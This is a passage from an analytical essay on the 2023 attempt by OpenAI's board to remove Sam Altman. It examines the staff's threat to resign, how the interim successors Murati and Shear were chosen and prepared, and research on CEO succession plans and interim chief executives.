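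Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to AI safety. She was supporting a threat that she did not want anyone to carry out. Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever also signed to try to save the company, and he said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

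Even so, the directors could not dismiss the letter, because it could cause real departures even if most signers were bluffing. Employees who see 700 signatures may expect more colleagues to leave than they did before, and that expectation can make leaving the better choice for them.

### When a board should hold firm

The directors also had to choose without knowing what staff would do. Suppose, again using invented scores, that they give 100 to holding firm and keeping the staff, 60 to reinstating the chief executive, and 0 to holding firm and losing the company. If *p* is the chance that the staff leave, holding firm has an average score of 100 × (1 − *p*), which beats reinstatement when *p* is below 40 percent.

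That limit changes with the scores:

- If the new chief executive is weak, so that keeping the staff is worth only 70, the board should hold firm only when *p* is below about 14 percent.
- If the directors can negotiate a settlement worth 75, with some of their conditions met, the limit is 25 percent.
- If they consider the company's collapse tolerable and score it at 50, they can accept a risk of up to 80 percent.
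- If they consider collapse worse than nothing and score it at −60, the limit is again 25 percent.

The last two cases help to explain why OpenAI's board reversed its decision even though Toner had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A director who believes this can hold firm against a very credible threat, because the charity exists to make AI benefit humanity and not to preserve a business. But the argument is strongest if destroying the company stops or slows its work. If Microsoft hired the whole staff, they would carry on the same research at a company that the charity's board did not control. Siegler points out that Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology.

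Toner's testimony fits this reading. She said the job offer "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the charity's mission. She did not explain why, but the offer would have made departures both more likely and more damaging to the mission.

By Tuesday, the other scores had also shifted in favor of settling. Shear was still new and had no team, and the proposed settlement met some of the directors' conditions. With figures like these, directors who saw at least a one-in-four chance of mass departures had good reason to settle.

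The directors could also have waited. The letter set no deadline, and they would have seen each day how many people actually resigned. Waiting makes sense if departures start slowly and the board can still settle after the first few. It is dangerous if the first people to leave are ones whom many others would follow, because most of the staff may be gone by the time the board learns that the threat was real.

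### Whether staff would have left

Murati testified that OpenAI was close to falling apart and that she had been "concerned about the company completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Few people were better placed to judge, since she was in contact with the board, the staff and Microsoft. But she had also spent the weekend working for Altman's return, and a real danger of collapse would be the best justification for that.

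Others agreed with her at the time. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern." An investor told The Irish Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Nadella testified that after Brockman left, he feared employees would leave in large numbers, according to Courthouse News. He had a commercial interest in hiring them, but Microsoft probably would not have prepared to spend $25 billion on the team unless it expected them to come.

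The evidence that the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was a bluff comes mainly from a December 2023 Business Insider article. A former employee who was still in touch with current staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeated the quotation. Another person said Altman was not the best chief executive but millions of dollars in equity were at stake. Wccftech, drawing on the same article, added that Microsoft's promise was only verbal and that one employee doubted it would pay for lost equity. A current employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow, and some staff had felt pressed to sign the letter.

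These accounts are anonymous, and the two outlets relied on the same set of interviews, so their reports don't independently confirm each other. People also found it easier to call the letter a bluff once it had succeeded. But Campbell's sworn testimony supports the idea that some people signed to avoid Microsoft, and the timing of Scott's promise confirms that staff had little firm information about pay when they signed.

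Nobody can know how many would have left, because the board backed down first. It seems unlikely that all 747 would have moved to Microsoft. It seems quite likely that a smaller group of senior researchers would have left, since several had already quit without any announced offer. Losing far fewer than 700 people could have crippled OpenAI. The share sale would probably have failed too, giving everyone else less reason to stay. Murati and the employees who called the threat a bluff could therefore both be right, because the company could have collapsed after the first groups left even if many people may not have wanted to leave.

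### What preparation could change

If a successor with standing among the researchers takes charge on the first day and respected colleagues publicly agree to stay, each employee has a reason to expect fewer departures. The board also gains more from holding firm if the successor is strong. With luck, the successor could persuade investors to go ahead with a pending share sale. In the example, saving the sale raises the tipping point from 50 to about 63 percent if staff half believe the job offer. If they fully believe it, the tipping point rises only from 20 to 40 percent, which is still low enough that leaving is the better choice under Morris and Shin's rule.

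The job offer makes the largest difference in the table, and advance notice could affect it. A partner that learns of the removal early and has reason to trust the successor might promise to support the company without offering to hire its staff. But it might also warn the chief executive or have a job offer ready sooner. Giving notice to the investors behind a tender offer carries the same risk but might prevent the sale from being cancelled.

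The employees in the example care only about money, so it leaves out how a convincing explanation from the board could change their preferences. Employees who accept the board's reasons may place more value on working under a new chief executive and be less eager for the old one to return. If the board explains itself publicly, employees also know that their colleagues have heard the explanation, whether it is convincing or weak.

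Staff would still be free to leave despite these preparations. California law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and a board cannot stop Salesforce or Google from recruiting them. It also cannot prevent a dismissed founder from starting a new company, or keep employees who are loyal enough to resign whatever anyone else does. Each employee's equity depends on the others staying, and the board cannot quickly change that. It could wait until a share sale has closed, so that staff no longer need the chief executive back to get their money, but they would then have one less reason to stay.

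## A successor chosen and prepared in advance

OpenAI's board had already chosen a successor when it dismissed Sam Altman. The document that four directors signed on 16 November 2023 made Mira Murati interim chief executive, so someone always had the authority to run the company. By Monday, hers was the first name on the letter calling on those directors to resign. Advice to name a successor would not have helped this board.

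The directors made Murati interim chief executive and "banked on [her] calming employees" while they searched for a permanent one, according to a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, quoted in Reece (2025). She had less than a day's warning. The other senior managers learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board had therefore prepared no colleague to help her calm several hundred people on Friday afternoon.

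### Five conditions for a successor

A name in a plan tells directors whom to call. Before a contested removal, they need to know five more things about that person:

- She has agreed to take over after a dismissal that the chief executive may fight, and to stay in the post if he tries to come back.
- She knows the grounds for the dismissal, including the ones she did not witness herself.
- She is ready to defend the decision to staff, or at least to tell them that she has heard the reasons and accepts them.
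- The senior people whom others would follow out of the company trust her.
- Her job, pay and prospects do not depend on the outgoing chief executive.

Few candidates will meet all five. An executive usually earns the trust of senior staff by working beside the chief executive for years, and he has often promoted her. A candidate with no ties to him probably has no ties to the staff either.

Directors can also feel safer than they are. If they are 80 percent sure of each of the five conditions, and the conditions are independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In practice the conditions are related, since a successor who knows the reasons is more likely to defend them. The board should still worry most about the condition it is least sure of.

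### Murati as interim chief executive

Murati seems to have accepted the post with reservations. Field reported for The Verge that, according to Helen Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. If Murati set this condition before the announcement, the board announced a successor who had not fully agreed. If she set it afterwards, the directors had announced her without finding out what her agreement depended on.

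What Murati knew about the board's reasons is harder to establish. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and says that when the directors asked her to take over, they did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman. They had told her by the night they replaced her, when she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". So she probably began the job without the board's full case and heard it only after her colleagues had spent a day or two demanding an explanation.

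She had supplied part of that case. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever says that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo to the independent directors came from her. He thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, but he did not definitely remember doing so.

But Murati's evidence covered only some of the grounds. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published an extract from Tasha McCauley's deposition in which McCauley confirmed six incidents that had counted against Altman:

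- He delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told directors that the joint safety board, which reviewed new releases, had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model.
- He did not tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without that review.
- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
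- He claimed that the legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

Murati could speak to the claim about the legal department from her own experience, and her screenshots documented it. The other claims mostly concerned what Altman had told the directors or kept from them. She could not have explained those to staff unless a director had first explained them to her.

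Murati did not defend the removal. Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" and said she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the decision. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model. Her lack of support in November 2023 was a serious loss, because the same statement from her as interim chief executive would have given staff something specific to consider.

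The directors share the blame for Murati's silence. Hagey writes that they felt unable to disclose that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence. They hoped she would reveal it herself. It was the most important thing she could have told the staff, but nothing in the published testimony shows that the directors settled this with her before the announcement.

Murati was an excellent choice in terms of trust. Microsoft publicly committed itself to working with her, and employees complained, among other grievances, that replacing her went "against the best interests of the company". But she used her standing to get Altman back.

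She was less dependent on Altman than a typical deputy. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about his management, which she apparently shared with him. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people caused chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear them from others. However, she had reason to think that criticizing him was risky, and she would be working for him again if he came back. By Mowshowitz's account, Altman responded to her complaints by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not take her feedback to the board. Sutskever's memo had a section on what he called subtle retaliation against her.

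### Toner's account and Murati's account

Toner and Murati agree on more than newspaper coverage of their testimony suggests. Both say that Murati raised serious concerns about Altman and did not support the board afterwards, but they disagree about whether she should have supported it.

In Toner's account, concerns from Murati and Sutskever had added significantly to the board's own, but Murati then held back when the board needed her. Toner testified that Murati did not understand, "either willfully or not," that she had a pivotal part in legitimizing the decision. Murati was waiting for the board to make its decision credible, which the directors thought required her support.

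Murati testified that her complaints about Altman were "completely management related" and that she had been asking him to lead with clarity and stop undermining her. Khaleej Times reported that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She also thought the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted", Lopatto and Field reported from court.

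Her position has been consistent. In March 2024, when the press was reporting on her part in the dismissal, she told staff that she had given the board feedback because it asked, and had repeated what she had already told Altman. She wrote that she had never supported the board's actions and had "fought the actions aggressively", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). That message alone is weak evidence, because she still worked for Altman and had reason to sound loyal. But she left OpenAI later that year and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. When she testified, she no longer needed to please him, and she criticized him sharply but still held the same view of the dismissal.

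In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, adds that she saw her job as providing continuity and getting the team back together. This is a good description of an interim chief executive's job. The directors had presumably expected her to provide that continuity under new leadership, but she concluded that the only way to restore it was to bring back the old leadership.

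Toner's word "passive" describes Murati's silence about her own role, but Murati actively opposed the removal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Hagey's account, reports that she and other executives at one point threatened that the executive team would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. By Sunday, she and several colleagues wanted Altman reinstated and the board to resign, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2023).

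Murati's account has a weakness too, because she treats the danger of collapse as something the board created and she had to respond to, when it depended partly on what she did. If she had told the staff on Friday that she had seen Altman's conduct at first hand and thought the directors were right, some of them might have waited. They might also have turned on her. She had to decide within hours whether to say this on behalf of a board whose process she did not trust.

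The board mistakenly treated a critic of Altman as a supporter of his dismissal. Someone who complains about her manager may want him to change or answer to a stronger board without wanting him gone. Sutskever, who did want Altman gone, never spoke to several of the executives his memo named. He testified that this "didn't occur to me" and that he had fully believed what Murati told him. Whether those executives confirmed or disputed the complaints, the directors would have learned which senior people were likely to support Murati once she took over, although every conversation would have increased the risk of a leak.

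### Emmett Shear's two days

Emmett Shear had almost the opposite strengths. The Conversation's *Who is Sam Altman, OpenAI’s wunderkind ex-CEO* observed that the board found him "in record time". The board had to move quickly because by Sunday night it needed someone who would take the job and not immediately try to reinstate Altman.

He was willing to serve in a contested removal and accepted after the dispute had become public. By his own account, he was also better informed than Murati had been on her first day. He wrote on X that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting and that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but he did not say what the reasoning was.

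He did not defend the decision either. In the same post he wrote that the board had handled the removal very badly, and he promised to hire an independent investigator to report on the events within 30 days. This was an honest approach for a newcomer with no first-hand knowledge of the dispute, but employees could infer from it that their new chief executive had not yet decided whether the dismissal was justified. They had no reason to accept the dismissal before he did, and most of them had signed the letter by the end of his first day.

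His lack of standing with the staff mattered more than anything he wrote. He did not know which researchers the others would follow, and they did not know him. His appointment in place of Murati had also angered people before he made any decisions, so he began with less goodwill than a stranger normally would.

Shear did not depend on Altman, but he had no stake in the board's decision either. He had not made it or gathered the evidence for it, and his reputation did not depend on its being right. When a settlement became possible, he helped bring it about, which was probably sensible for OpenAI. But a board that wants a CEO's removal to last takes a risk by appointing a neutral outsider, who may decide that the company would be better off if the directors gave in.

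More preparation would have solved some of these problems. If the directors had approached Shear a month earlier, they could have shown him the memo, let him question the people behind it and agreed on what he would say on the first morning. But he would still have had no following among the researchers, because an outsider needs months to earn one and would have to do so while the chief executive he might replace was still in charge.

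### Which kind of person to choose

Boards facing an urgent removal usually consider four kinds of candidate. The table compares them by what their jobs allow them to do in the first week. Individuals differ, so a board should give more weight to what it knows about a particular person than to the table.

| Candidate | What they can do in the first week | What they will find difficult |
|---|---|---|
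| Operating deputy, such as a chief operating or technology officer | Run the company from the first hour, and speak to senior staff as a colleague | Criticize someone they have served, and avoid the suspicion that they plotted for the job |
| Finance chief | Keep payroll, contracts and any share sale going, and reassure investors | Settle disputes about research, and persuade researchers to stay |
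| Independent director | Explain the board's reasons at first hand, and start without a new briefing | Manage people they barely know, and seem neutral about a decision they voted for |
| Outsider | Review the dispute without owing anything to either side | Learn whose departure would matter most before those people leave |

OpenAI's other operating deputies would probably have been no better for the board than Murati. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was helping Altman and Nadella estimate the cost of the move to Microsoft. Deputies work closely together, so once several have sided with the chief executive, a board will struggle to find one who hasn't.

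An AI company can easily overlook the advantage of having a finance chief as successor when a share sale is pending. The finance chief can assure buyers that the accounts are in order and the company will honor its contracts, which helps protect the money employees expect from the sale. Nvidia's board turned to its finance chief, Colette Kress, during Jensen Huang's 11-day absence in November 2026. But a finance chief who has never run a research group cannot credibly promise researchers that their projects will get the computing power they need.

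Among OpenAI's independent directors, Adam D'Angelo had the most obvious experience for the job of chief executive, since he was already running a company, Quora. But Quora sold a product called Poe that used models from OpenAI and its competitors, and in April 2023 Altman had told the board that this conflict of interest had grown too large. Toner testified that the conflict did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on, because Quora was not training competing models of its own. Altman's supporters would surely have raised it again if D'Angelo had replaced him.

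An outside candidate may already know the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom the board also considered, had worked at OpenAI and had the technical reputation that Shear lacked. He would have needed little time to understand the research. But employees might have seen his appointment as a takeover by a competitor, and he had his own company to run.

An operating deputy is probably the best choice to lead an AI company for the first week, if she really accepts the decision to remove the chief executive. She is the only one of the four who can reassure researchers about their work on the afternoon of the removal. The board should not expect her to defend the decision as well. An independent director can answer questions about the grounds, while the deputy says only that she has heard them, accepts them and is staying. OpenAI's directors left Murati to both reassure staff and defend the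 decision, though she had not agreed to do either unconditionally.

A board that cannot find such a deputy should know this before it votes. It can then prepare an outsider, delay the removal, or go ahead knowing that it may have to run the company without much of its senior staff.

### The argument that a credible successor makes a removal hold

People who recommend naming a successor tend to assume that the right person would have saved the board's decision. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

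1. Employees decide whether to leave partly by guessing what their colleagues will do.
2. A trusted successor who takes charge at once leads them to expect fewer departures, and makes staying more attractive.
3. The successor keeps supporting the board when the former chief executive and her own colleagues press her to change sides.
4. Her influence on the staff outweighs the pull of the former chief executive and of any job offers.
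5. If the staff stay, partners and investors accept the new chief executive, and the directors have no reason to reverse their decision.

OpenAI's staff clearly did watch each other, since the value of their equity depended on how many colleagues stayed.

It is less certain that a trusted successor can persuade employees to stay. Murati's signature carried weight, but she was siding with Altman, and most of her colleagues were already leaning toward him. She would have been asking much more of them if she had told them to trust a board that had not explained itself. Her support for the board would probably have mattered most to employees who had no strong views about Altman.

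The succession at OpenAI failed because the successor the directors chose used her influence with the staff against them. Altman could contact her directly throughout the weekend, and the executives around her wanted him back. A successor who will face that pressure needs to have thought about it beforehand and to have colleagues who agree with her.

How much influence the successor would need depends on the job offers. In the earlier example with invented figures, staying is worth $3 million to each employee once the share sale collapses, and staff leave for an offer worth more than half of that. A half-believed offer is worth exactly half as much as staying, so she could keep the staff by making staying slightly more attractive. To beat a fully believed offer of $2.4 million, she would have to raise the value of staying above $4.8 million, which means adding more than $1.8 million per employee.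 If the share sale survives, staying is already worth $4 million, so she would have to add just over $0.8 million.

A good successor can therefore decide a close contest. If employees fully believe a partner's offer to hire the whole team, she probably also needs either a share sale that goes ahead or the partner's agreement not to hire them all.

There is fairly good evidence for the claim that everyone else would accept the new chief executive if the staff stayed. Microsoft was at first prepared to work with Murati. Sutskever withdrew his support for the dismissal because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", according to a deposition extract that Heath published. If the staff had stayed, he would not have had that reason. Directors can also change their minds for other reasons, such as new evidence that the dismissal was unfair, which a successor cannot and should not prevent.

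A credible successor therefore makes a removal more likely to hold if she stays on the board's side and employees do not have a better offer that they fully believe. Advocates of the argument usually draw a stronger conclusion. The directors can learn a good deal about the successor in advance, but they have much less control over whether employees get a better offer.

### A deputy who owes her post to the chief executive

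Murati's case is weaker evidence than it might seem for the objection that the best-placed successor will always be loyal to the person who promoted her. She had criticized Altman in writing, and she continued to do so under oath after she left. Gratitude therefore explains her conduct poorly, and she may instead have wanted to avoid ending up on the losing side.

A deputy who supports the board will lead the company if the removal holds. If it fails, she will either lose her job or work for a man she helped to dismiss. Suppose, again with invented scores, that success is worth 1 to her and failure is worth −2. If *q* is the chance that the removal holds, supporting the board is worthwhile when *q* × 1 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 2, or when *q* is above two-thirds. Few people would put it that high on a chaotic Friday evening, so a cautious deputy waits. But her support would itself raise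 *q*, so waiting makes the removal less likely to hold. Toner understood this, but the directors had done little to make the risk worth taking.

A board can reduce what the deputy stands to lose by giving her a contract that pays her salary and protects her equity if a later chief executive dismisses her within, say, two years. The contract would bind the company even if a new board disliked it. If this cuts her loss in a failed attempt from 2 to 0.5, she needs only a one-in-three chance of success to support the board. The directors would have to set the amount carefully, because staff who learn of a very large payment will conclude that the board bought her agreement.

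### A named heir who becomes a rival

Naming an heir can also cause the conflict the plan is meant to prepare for. The chief executive may see the heir as a threat and shut her out of important decisions, or the heir may start looking for reasons to take over sooner. The danger is greatest if the heir is also the main source of complaints about the chief executive. Even if every complaint is true, she gains from being believed, and anyone who wants to discredit the removal can point this out.

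Murati was in this position, which may help explain why she kept quiet. If she had told her team that she had supplied evidence against Altman before receiving his job, many would have assumed she had wanted the job all along. The simplest remedy is to choose someone other than the main witness. If no other candidate is good enough, the board needs evidence from people who have nothing to gain, so that the case does not rest on the new chief executive's word.

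Directors can deal with the more general rivalry by making the emergency plan routine. If the plan names two or three people in order and the board reviews it every year, the chief executive has no particular reason to suspect any of them. The chief executive will usually know who is on that list, so the directors can make a separate, confidential choice for a contested removal and tell the successor only when they are close to a decision. The successor then has less time to prepare, but does not have to work for years beside a chief executive who knows she may replace him.

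### What a plan can do about loyalty

The remaining objection, that no document can make a person loyal, is correct, and a board that relies on a signed promise is deceiving itself. A successor may agree in good faith and change her mind a few days later, when friends are resigning and she learns something that the directors left out. Nor should she promise to support the directors whatever happens. If their evidence turns out to be wrong, the company is better off with an interim chief executive who will tell them so.

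A plan can require the directors to test the successor's support for the removal before the final vote. One of them can take her through the evidence and ask her to write, in her own words, what she would tell the staff on the first day. If she cannot write it, or writes that she would try to bring the chief executive back, the board learns that it lacks her support without finding out in public, as OpenAI's directors did over a weekend. She should also name the facts that would change her mind, so that the directors can check them before they vote.

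The plan needs a second candidate who has also heard the evidence and discussed taking the job. OpenAI's board began looking for one only after its first choice had turned against it, and it had no time to prepare whoever it found. But each person who hears the evidence and declines the job knows that a removal is coming, and the board has to trust them to keep quiet.

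## What research on successions and interim chief executives has measured

The usual advice on succession, to plan early and replace a departing chief executive quickly, rests mostly on studies of listed American companies. These studies cover thousands of chief executive changes, including hundreds of forced departures, so they are a better guide to how successions normally go than the five-day episode at OpenAI. The researchers measured share prices, profits and how long people stayed in their jobs, but none seems to have counted how often a dismissed chief executive got the job back.

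### How many boards have a successor ready

The National Association of Corporate Directors, a membership body for American directors, asked about chief executive succession in a 2024 survey. Its *Survey Analysis* (2024) reports that 30 percent of respondents from public companies had no successor who could fill the role effectively if the chief executive left tomorrow, and another 10 percent did not know whether they had one. Yet 71 percent had chosen an interim chief executive for an emergency. At least one board in ten therefore had an interim but no successor it could confidently name.

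Newer surveys measure directors' priorities rather than their readiness. Corporate Board Member (2026) found in January that 18 percent of directors listed a review of the succession plan among their priorities, while 38 percent listed using AI across the business. HR Dive reported that directors ranked chief executive succession as the board practice most in need of improvement in 2026. It described a survey of more than 24,000 NACD members, but that figure is probably NACD's total membership, since the charts NACD published from its 2026 outlook survey are based on about 366 responses.

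The published questions don't distinguish a stand-in who would serve after a death from one who would serve against the chief executive's wishes. OpenAI's board could have answered yes to the question about an emergency interim on 16 November 2023, when four directors signed the document appointing Mira Murati. Probably far fewer than 71 percent of boards are ready for a contested removal.

### Companies that disclose a succession plan

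*CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022) is the most direct attempt to measure what a succession plan does. It covers 3,280 changes of chief executive at listed American companies between 1994 and 2010. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li searched the companies' regulatory filings and counted a change as planned only if the company had disclosed a succession plan at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change. By that definition, 12.9 percent of the changes were planned. The share of companies disclosing a plan rose from about 5 percent in 1994 to 36 percent in 2010.

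In these documents, the companies described their succession process, such as which committee reviews candidates and what part the current chief executive plays. They never named candidates, and they never published a detailed timetable or the level of performance that would trigger a dismissal. Some boards may have privately had a successor in mind, but the study cannot identify those boards.

Even so, companies with plans had calmer successions. The table shows how much less often each outcome occurred at companies with a plan, after the researchers allowed for differences such as company size and profitability. The last column compares companies with a plan only to similar companies without one.

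| Outcome | Share of all changes | Difference with a plan, all companies | Difference with a plan, similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced departure of the old chief executive | 28% | 6.6 points lower | 5.6 points lower |
| New chief executive replaced within a year | 20% | 7.1 points lower | 8.1 points lower |
| Other top executives replaced within two years | 55% | 7.5 points lower | 10 points lower |

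"Forced departures" here include resignations under pressure as well as removals, and the researchers had to infer some of the cases. They counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60 and the press did not give death, poor health or another job as the reason. They did the same for a retirement that the press had not reported at least six months ahead.

Share prices were also steadier. In the year of the change, annual volatility (a measure of how much the price moves) was 4.8 percentage points lower at companies with plans than at similar companies without them.

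Companies with succession plans forced out fewer chief executives overall, but they seemed more ready to do so when results were poor. In the three years before 2006, when a company's shares had trailed the market by 50 percentage points, the chance of a forced departure rose by about 2.9 percentage points with a plan and 2.0 without. Cvijanović and colleagues conclude that planning prepares a board to dismiss a chief executive.

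Their later results are more mixed. At the end of 2006, the SEC made companies disclose more about the targets behind executive pay. Over the next three years, companies without plans reacted more strongly than companies with plans to poor share returns, but still less strongly to poor profits.

*Why Do So Many Firms Lack CEO Succession Plans?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes research with a similar result. Boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance if they had promoted that person from inside the company under a succession plan. The researchers suggest that planning teaches directors more about the internal candidates, so they can judge the chief executive sooner. This would help a board decide whether to remove a chief executive. OpenAI's directors made that decision without a public plan but had trouble afterward.

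*CEO Succession Roulette* reports that when the previous chief executive had been forced out, the new one lasted about three times as long at a company with a succession plan as at one without. That estimate is too large to take literally. It accounts for each person's ability by comparing chief executives with themselves, so it depends on the small number who appear in the data more than once.

### Why companies with plans may do better anyway

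Comparisons of companies with and without succession plans have a selection problem. Companies choose whether to plan, and the ones that do may differ in other ways that make their successions calmer.

Companies with succession plans could have fewer forced departures even if the plans had no effect, because well-run companies may be both more likely to have a plan and less likely to force out their chief executive. Suppose 60 of 100 well-run companies have a plan, compared with 20 of 100 troubled ones, and each company has one succession. If well-run companies force out their chief executive in 10 percent of successions and troubled companies in 40 percent, whether or not they have a plan, there would be 14 forced departures among the 80 companies with plans (17.5 percent) and 36 among the 120 without (30 percent).

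Among the companies studied, those with more independent directors on their boards were more likely to disclose a succession plan. Companies were less likely to have one if the chief executive had served for a long time or owned an unusually large share of the company. Those chief executives are also among the hardest to dismiss, so the boards that most needed a plan were probably the least likely to have one.

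Cvijanović and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching. They estimated how likely each company was to have a plan, given its size, age, share returns, board and chief executive, and then compared each planned change with up to five unplanned ones from the same industry and year at companies with the closest estimates. The results were much the same in this matched sample of 427 planned changes and 1,103 unplanned ones.

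Matching adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure, so it cannot account for whether the directors trust one another or whether the chief executive has been withholding information from them.

Another difficulty is that some of the calm in the table may come from how the researchers defined planned changes and forced departures. If a messy dismissal overwhelmed a company's plan, the filing might well not mention the plan, and the change would then count as unplanned. Retirements create a milder version of the same problem, because a company that plans is likely to announce a retirement well ahead, and an early announcement helps keep a departure from counting as forced.

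A better test would look at companies that started planning for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. *Does CEO Succession Planning (Disclosure) Create Shareholder Value?* (McConnell and Qi, 2022) came closer by using the SEC staff's 2009 change of position on succession proposals, which put pressure on companies from outside. Cvijanović and colleagues describe the study as showing that disclosure is a credible sign of real planning and raised the value of some companies. That is stronger evidence that planning is worth something to shareholders, but we can learn little from it about dismissals.

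Consultants' comparisons often make no adjustment for selection. FM magazine's *The cost of a forced CEO succession* reports that chief executives who took over after a forced departure stayed for a median of 4.2 years, compared with 5.6 years after a planned succession. Boards mostly force chief executives out when a company is in trouble, and the successor inherits that trouble, so the forced departure itself may not explain the shorter tenure.

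### Deaths, sudden departures and delay

Deaths largely avoid the selection problem because the board does not decide when they happen. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) covers 449 deaths of chief executives, 152 of them sudden. Many of the deaths caused the share price to rise or fall a great deal. Shareholders evidently thought that some chief executives were valuable and that others were overpaid or wrong for the company. So a board that believes it has the wrong person may be right that the company would be worth more without them.

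Deaths give researchers the cleanest evidence of what a chief executive is worth to a company. However, they provide almost no evidence of what happens when a chief executive resists removal, for example by calling investors or taking a job at Microsoft.

Rivolta (2014), in *The Roles Boards Play in CEO Succession Planning*, compared planned retirements with unexpected departures, including deaths and illnesses, in a sample of 919 chief executive changes. She could not observe planning directly, so she used the number of days between the announcement and the departure as a proxy. Shorter notice was associated with weaker share performance and larger cuts in investment. She estimated that a lack of planning costs a company about $136 million when its chief executive leaves unexpectedly.

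That figure is better understood as the harm done by the surprise of a chief executive's sudden death. Even a company with a good succession plan gets no warning. The study doesn't separate companies that had an emergency plan from those that had none.

Rivolta also found that the companies most resilient to a sudden departure had other executives on the board besides the chief executive, as well as outside directors with many connections. Companies with neither did worst. Executives on the board know the business and can take over quickly, but in a dispute they may take sides, as Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI.

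Research on delay is more favorable to slow boards than most of the advice is. *Worth the wait?* (Rivolta, 2018) found that companies that took longer to appoint a successor after an unplanned departure did better on average. *Lame Duck CEOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study of 1,739 CEO changes. In 31 percent of them, the company announced the departure without naming a successor, and those companies did better than expected during the wait. Perhaps a longer search finds a better person, or perhaps only healthy companies are able to wait, which would be the selection problem again.

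Rivolta found two exceptions. Companies with volatile share prices did worse, and so did companies whose chief executive had been hired away by another employer. OpenAI had no listed shares, but the prospects for its employees' share sale changed several times in a few days, and Microsoft was ready to employ Altman. The average result therefore offers little reassurance to an AI company in a similar position.

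Many of the slow successions also relied on the outgoing chief executive staying at the company, which a board loses when it dismisses someone. The chief executives in the *Lame Duck CEOs* study were still in the post during the search. In 57 percent of the changes that Cvijanović and colleagues examined, the outgoing chief executive stayed on in another role, such as chairman. After a contested removal, the board has to appoint an interim chief executive while it looks for a successor.

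### Companies under an interim chief executive

Interim appointments have a poor reputation, which some evidence supports. Ballinger and Marcel (2010), in *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance*, studied appointments with titles such as interim or acting chief executive. They found that listed American companies used such appointments widely and performed worse while the interim was in charge.

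In *CEO Succession Roulette*, Cvijanović and colleagues counted any successor who was replaced within a year as an interim. Their figure would therefore include a permanent chief executive replaced after eight months and miss an interim who stayed for fourteen. Their finding that succession plans make interim appointments less likely is therefore about very short tenures.

*The Selection of an Interim CEO*, which examined 375 successions from 1998 to 2005, found that boards were more likely to choose an interim under certain conditions of succession. If those conditions are difficult, they may explain both why a company needed an interim and why it did badly. The reason for the vacancy does seem to matter, because research that looked separately at forced departures did not find poor performance under the interims who followed. A board that has just dismissed its chief executive therefore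 has less to fear from appointing an interim than the overall average suggests.

Interviews help explain how an interim period can do harm. One interim chief executive quoted in Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* postponed hiring weeks before a permanent appointment, saying, "I didn't want to stack the company with expensive talent." Senior executives may also leave because they are competing for the top job or dislike the uncertainty. Uncertainty among senior staff clearly mattered at OpenAI, but postponed hiring can't have made much difference there, because Murati and Emmett Shear each served for about two days.

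An interim appointment can affect a company's performance even after the interim leaves. In *Interim CEO Successions*, Langan and Deuschel studied large, medium-sized and small listed companies from 2002 to 2016. Their results broadly supported their expectation that companies do worse under a permanent chief executive who follows an interim than under one who takes over directly, with exceptions where a more careful search pays off.

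Boards may also become too patient with the person they choose. *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?* (2026) found that chief executives who followed an interim were considerably less likely to leave early because of poor performance. Directors seemed to want to spare the company another upheaval, and their concern may be justified, since early exits were associated with falls in market value. After a contested removal, this reluctance would help the new chief executive keep the job even if the board had chosen badly.

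### What boards act as if a dismissal costs

Boards rarely dismiss their chief executive in any given year. In the sample used by Cvijanović and colleagues, 10.7 percent of companies changed chief executive each year and 27.5 percent of those changes were forced, so about 3 percent of companies forced out their chief executive each year. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* uses exechange's own scoring system and puts forced exits at about three in ten of all departures from 2017 to 2025.

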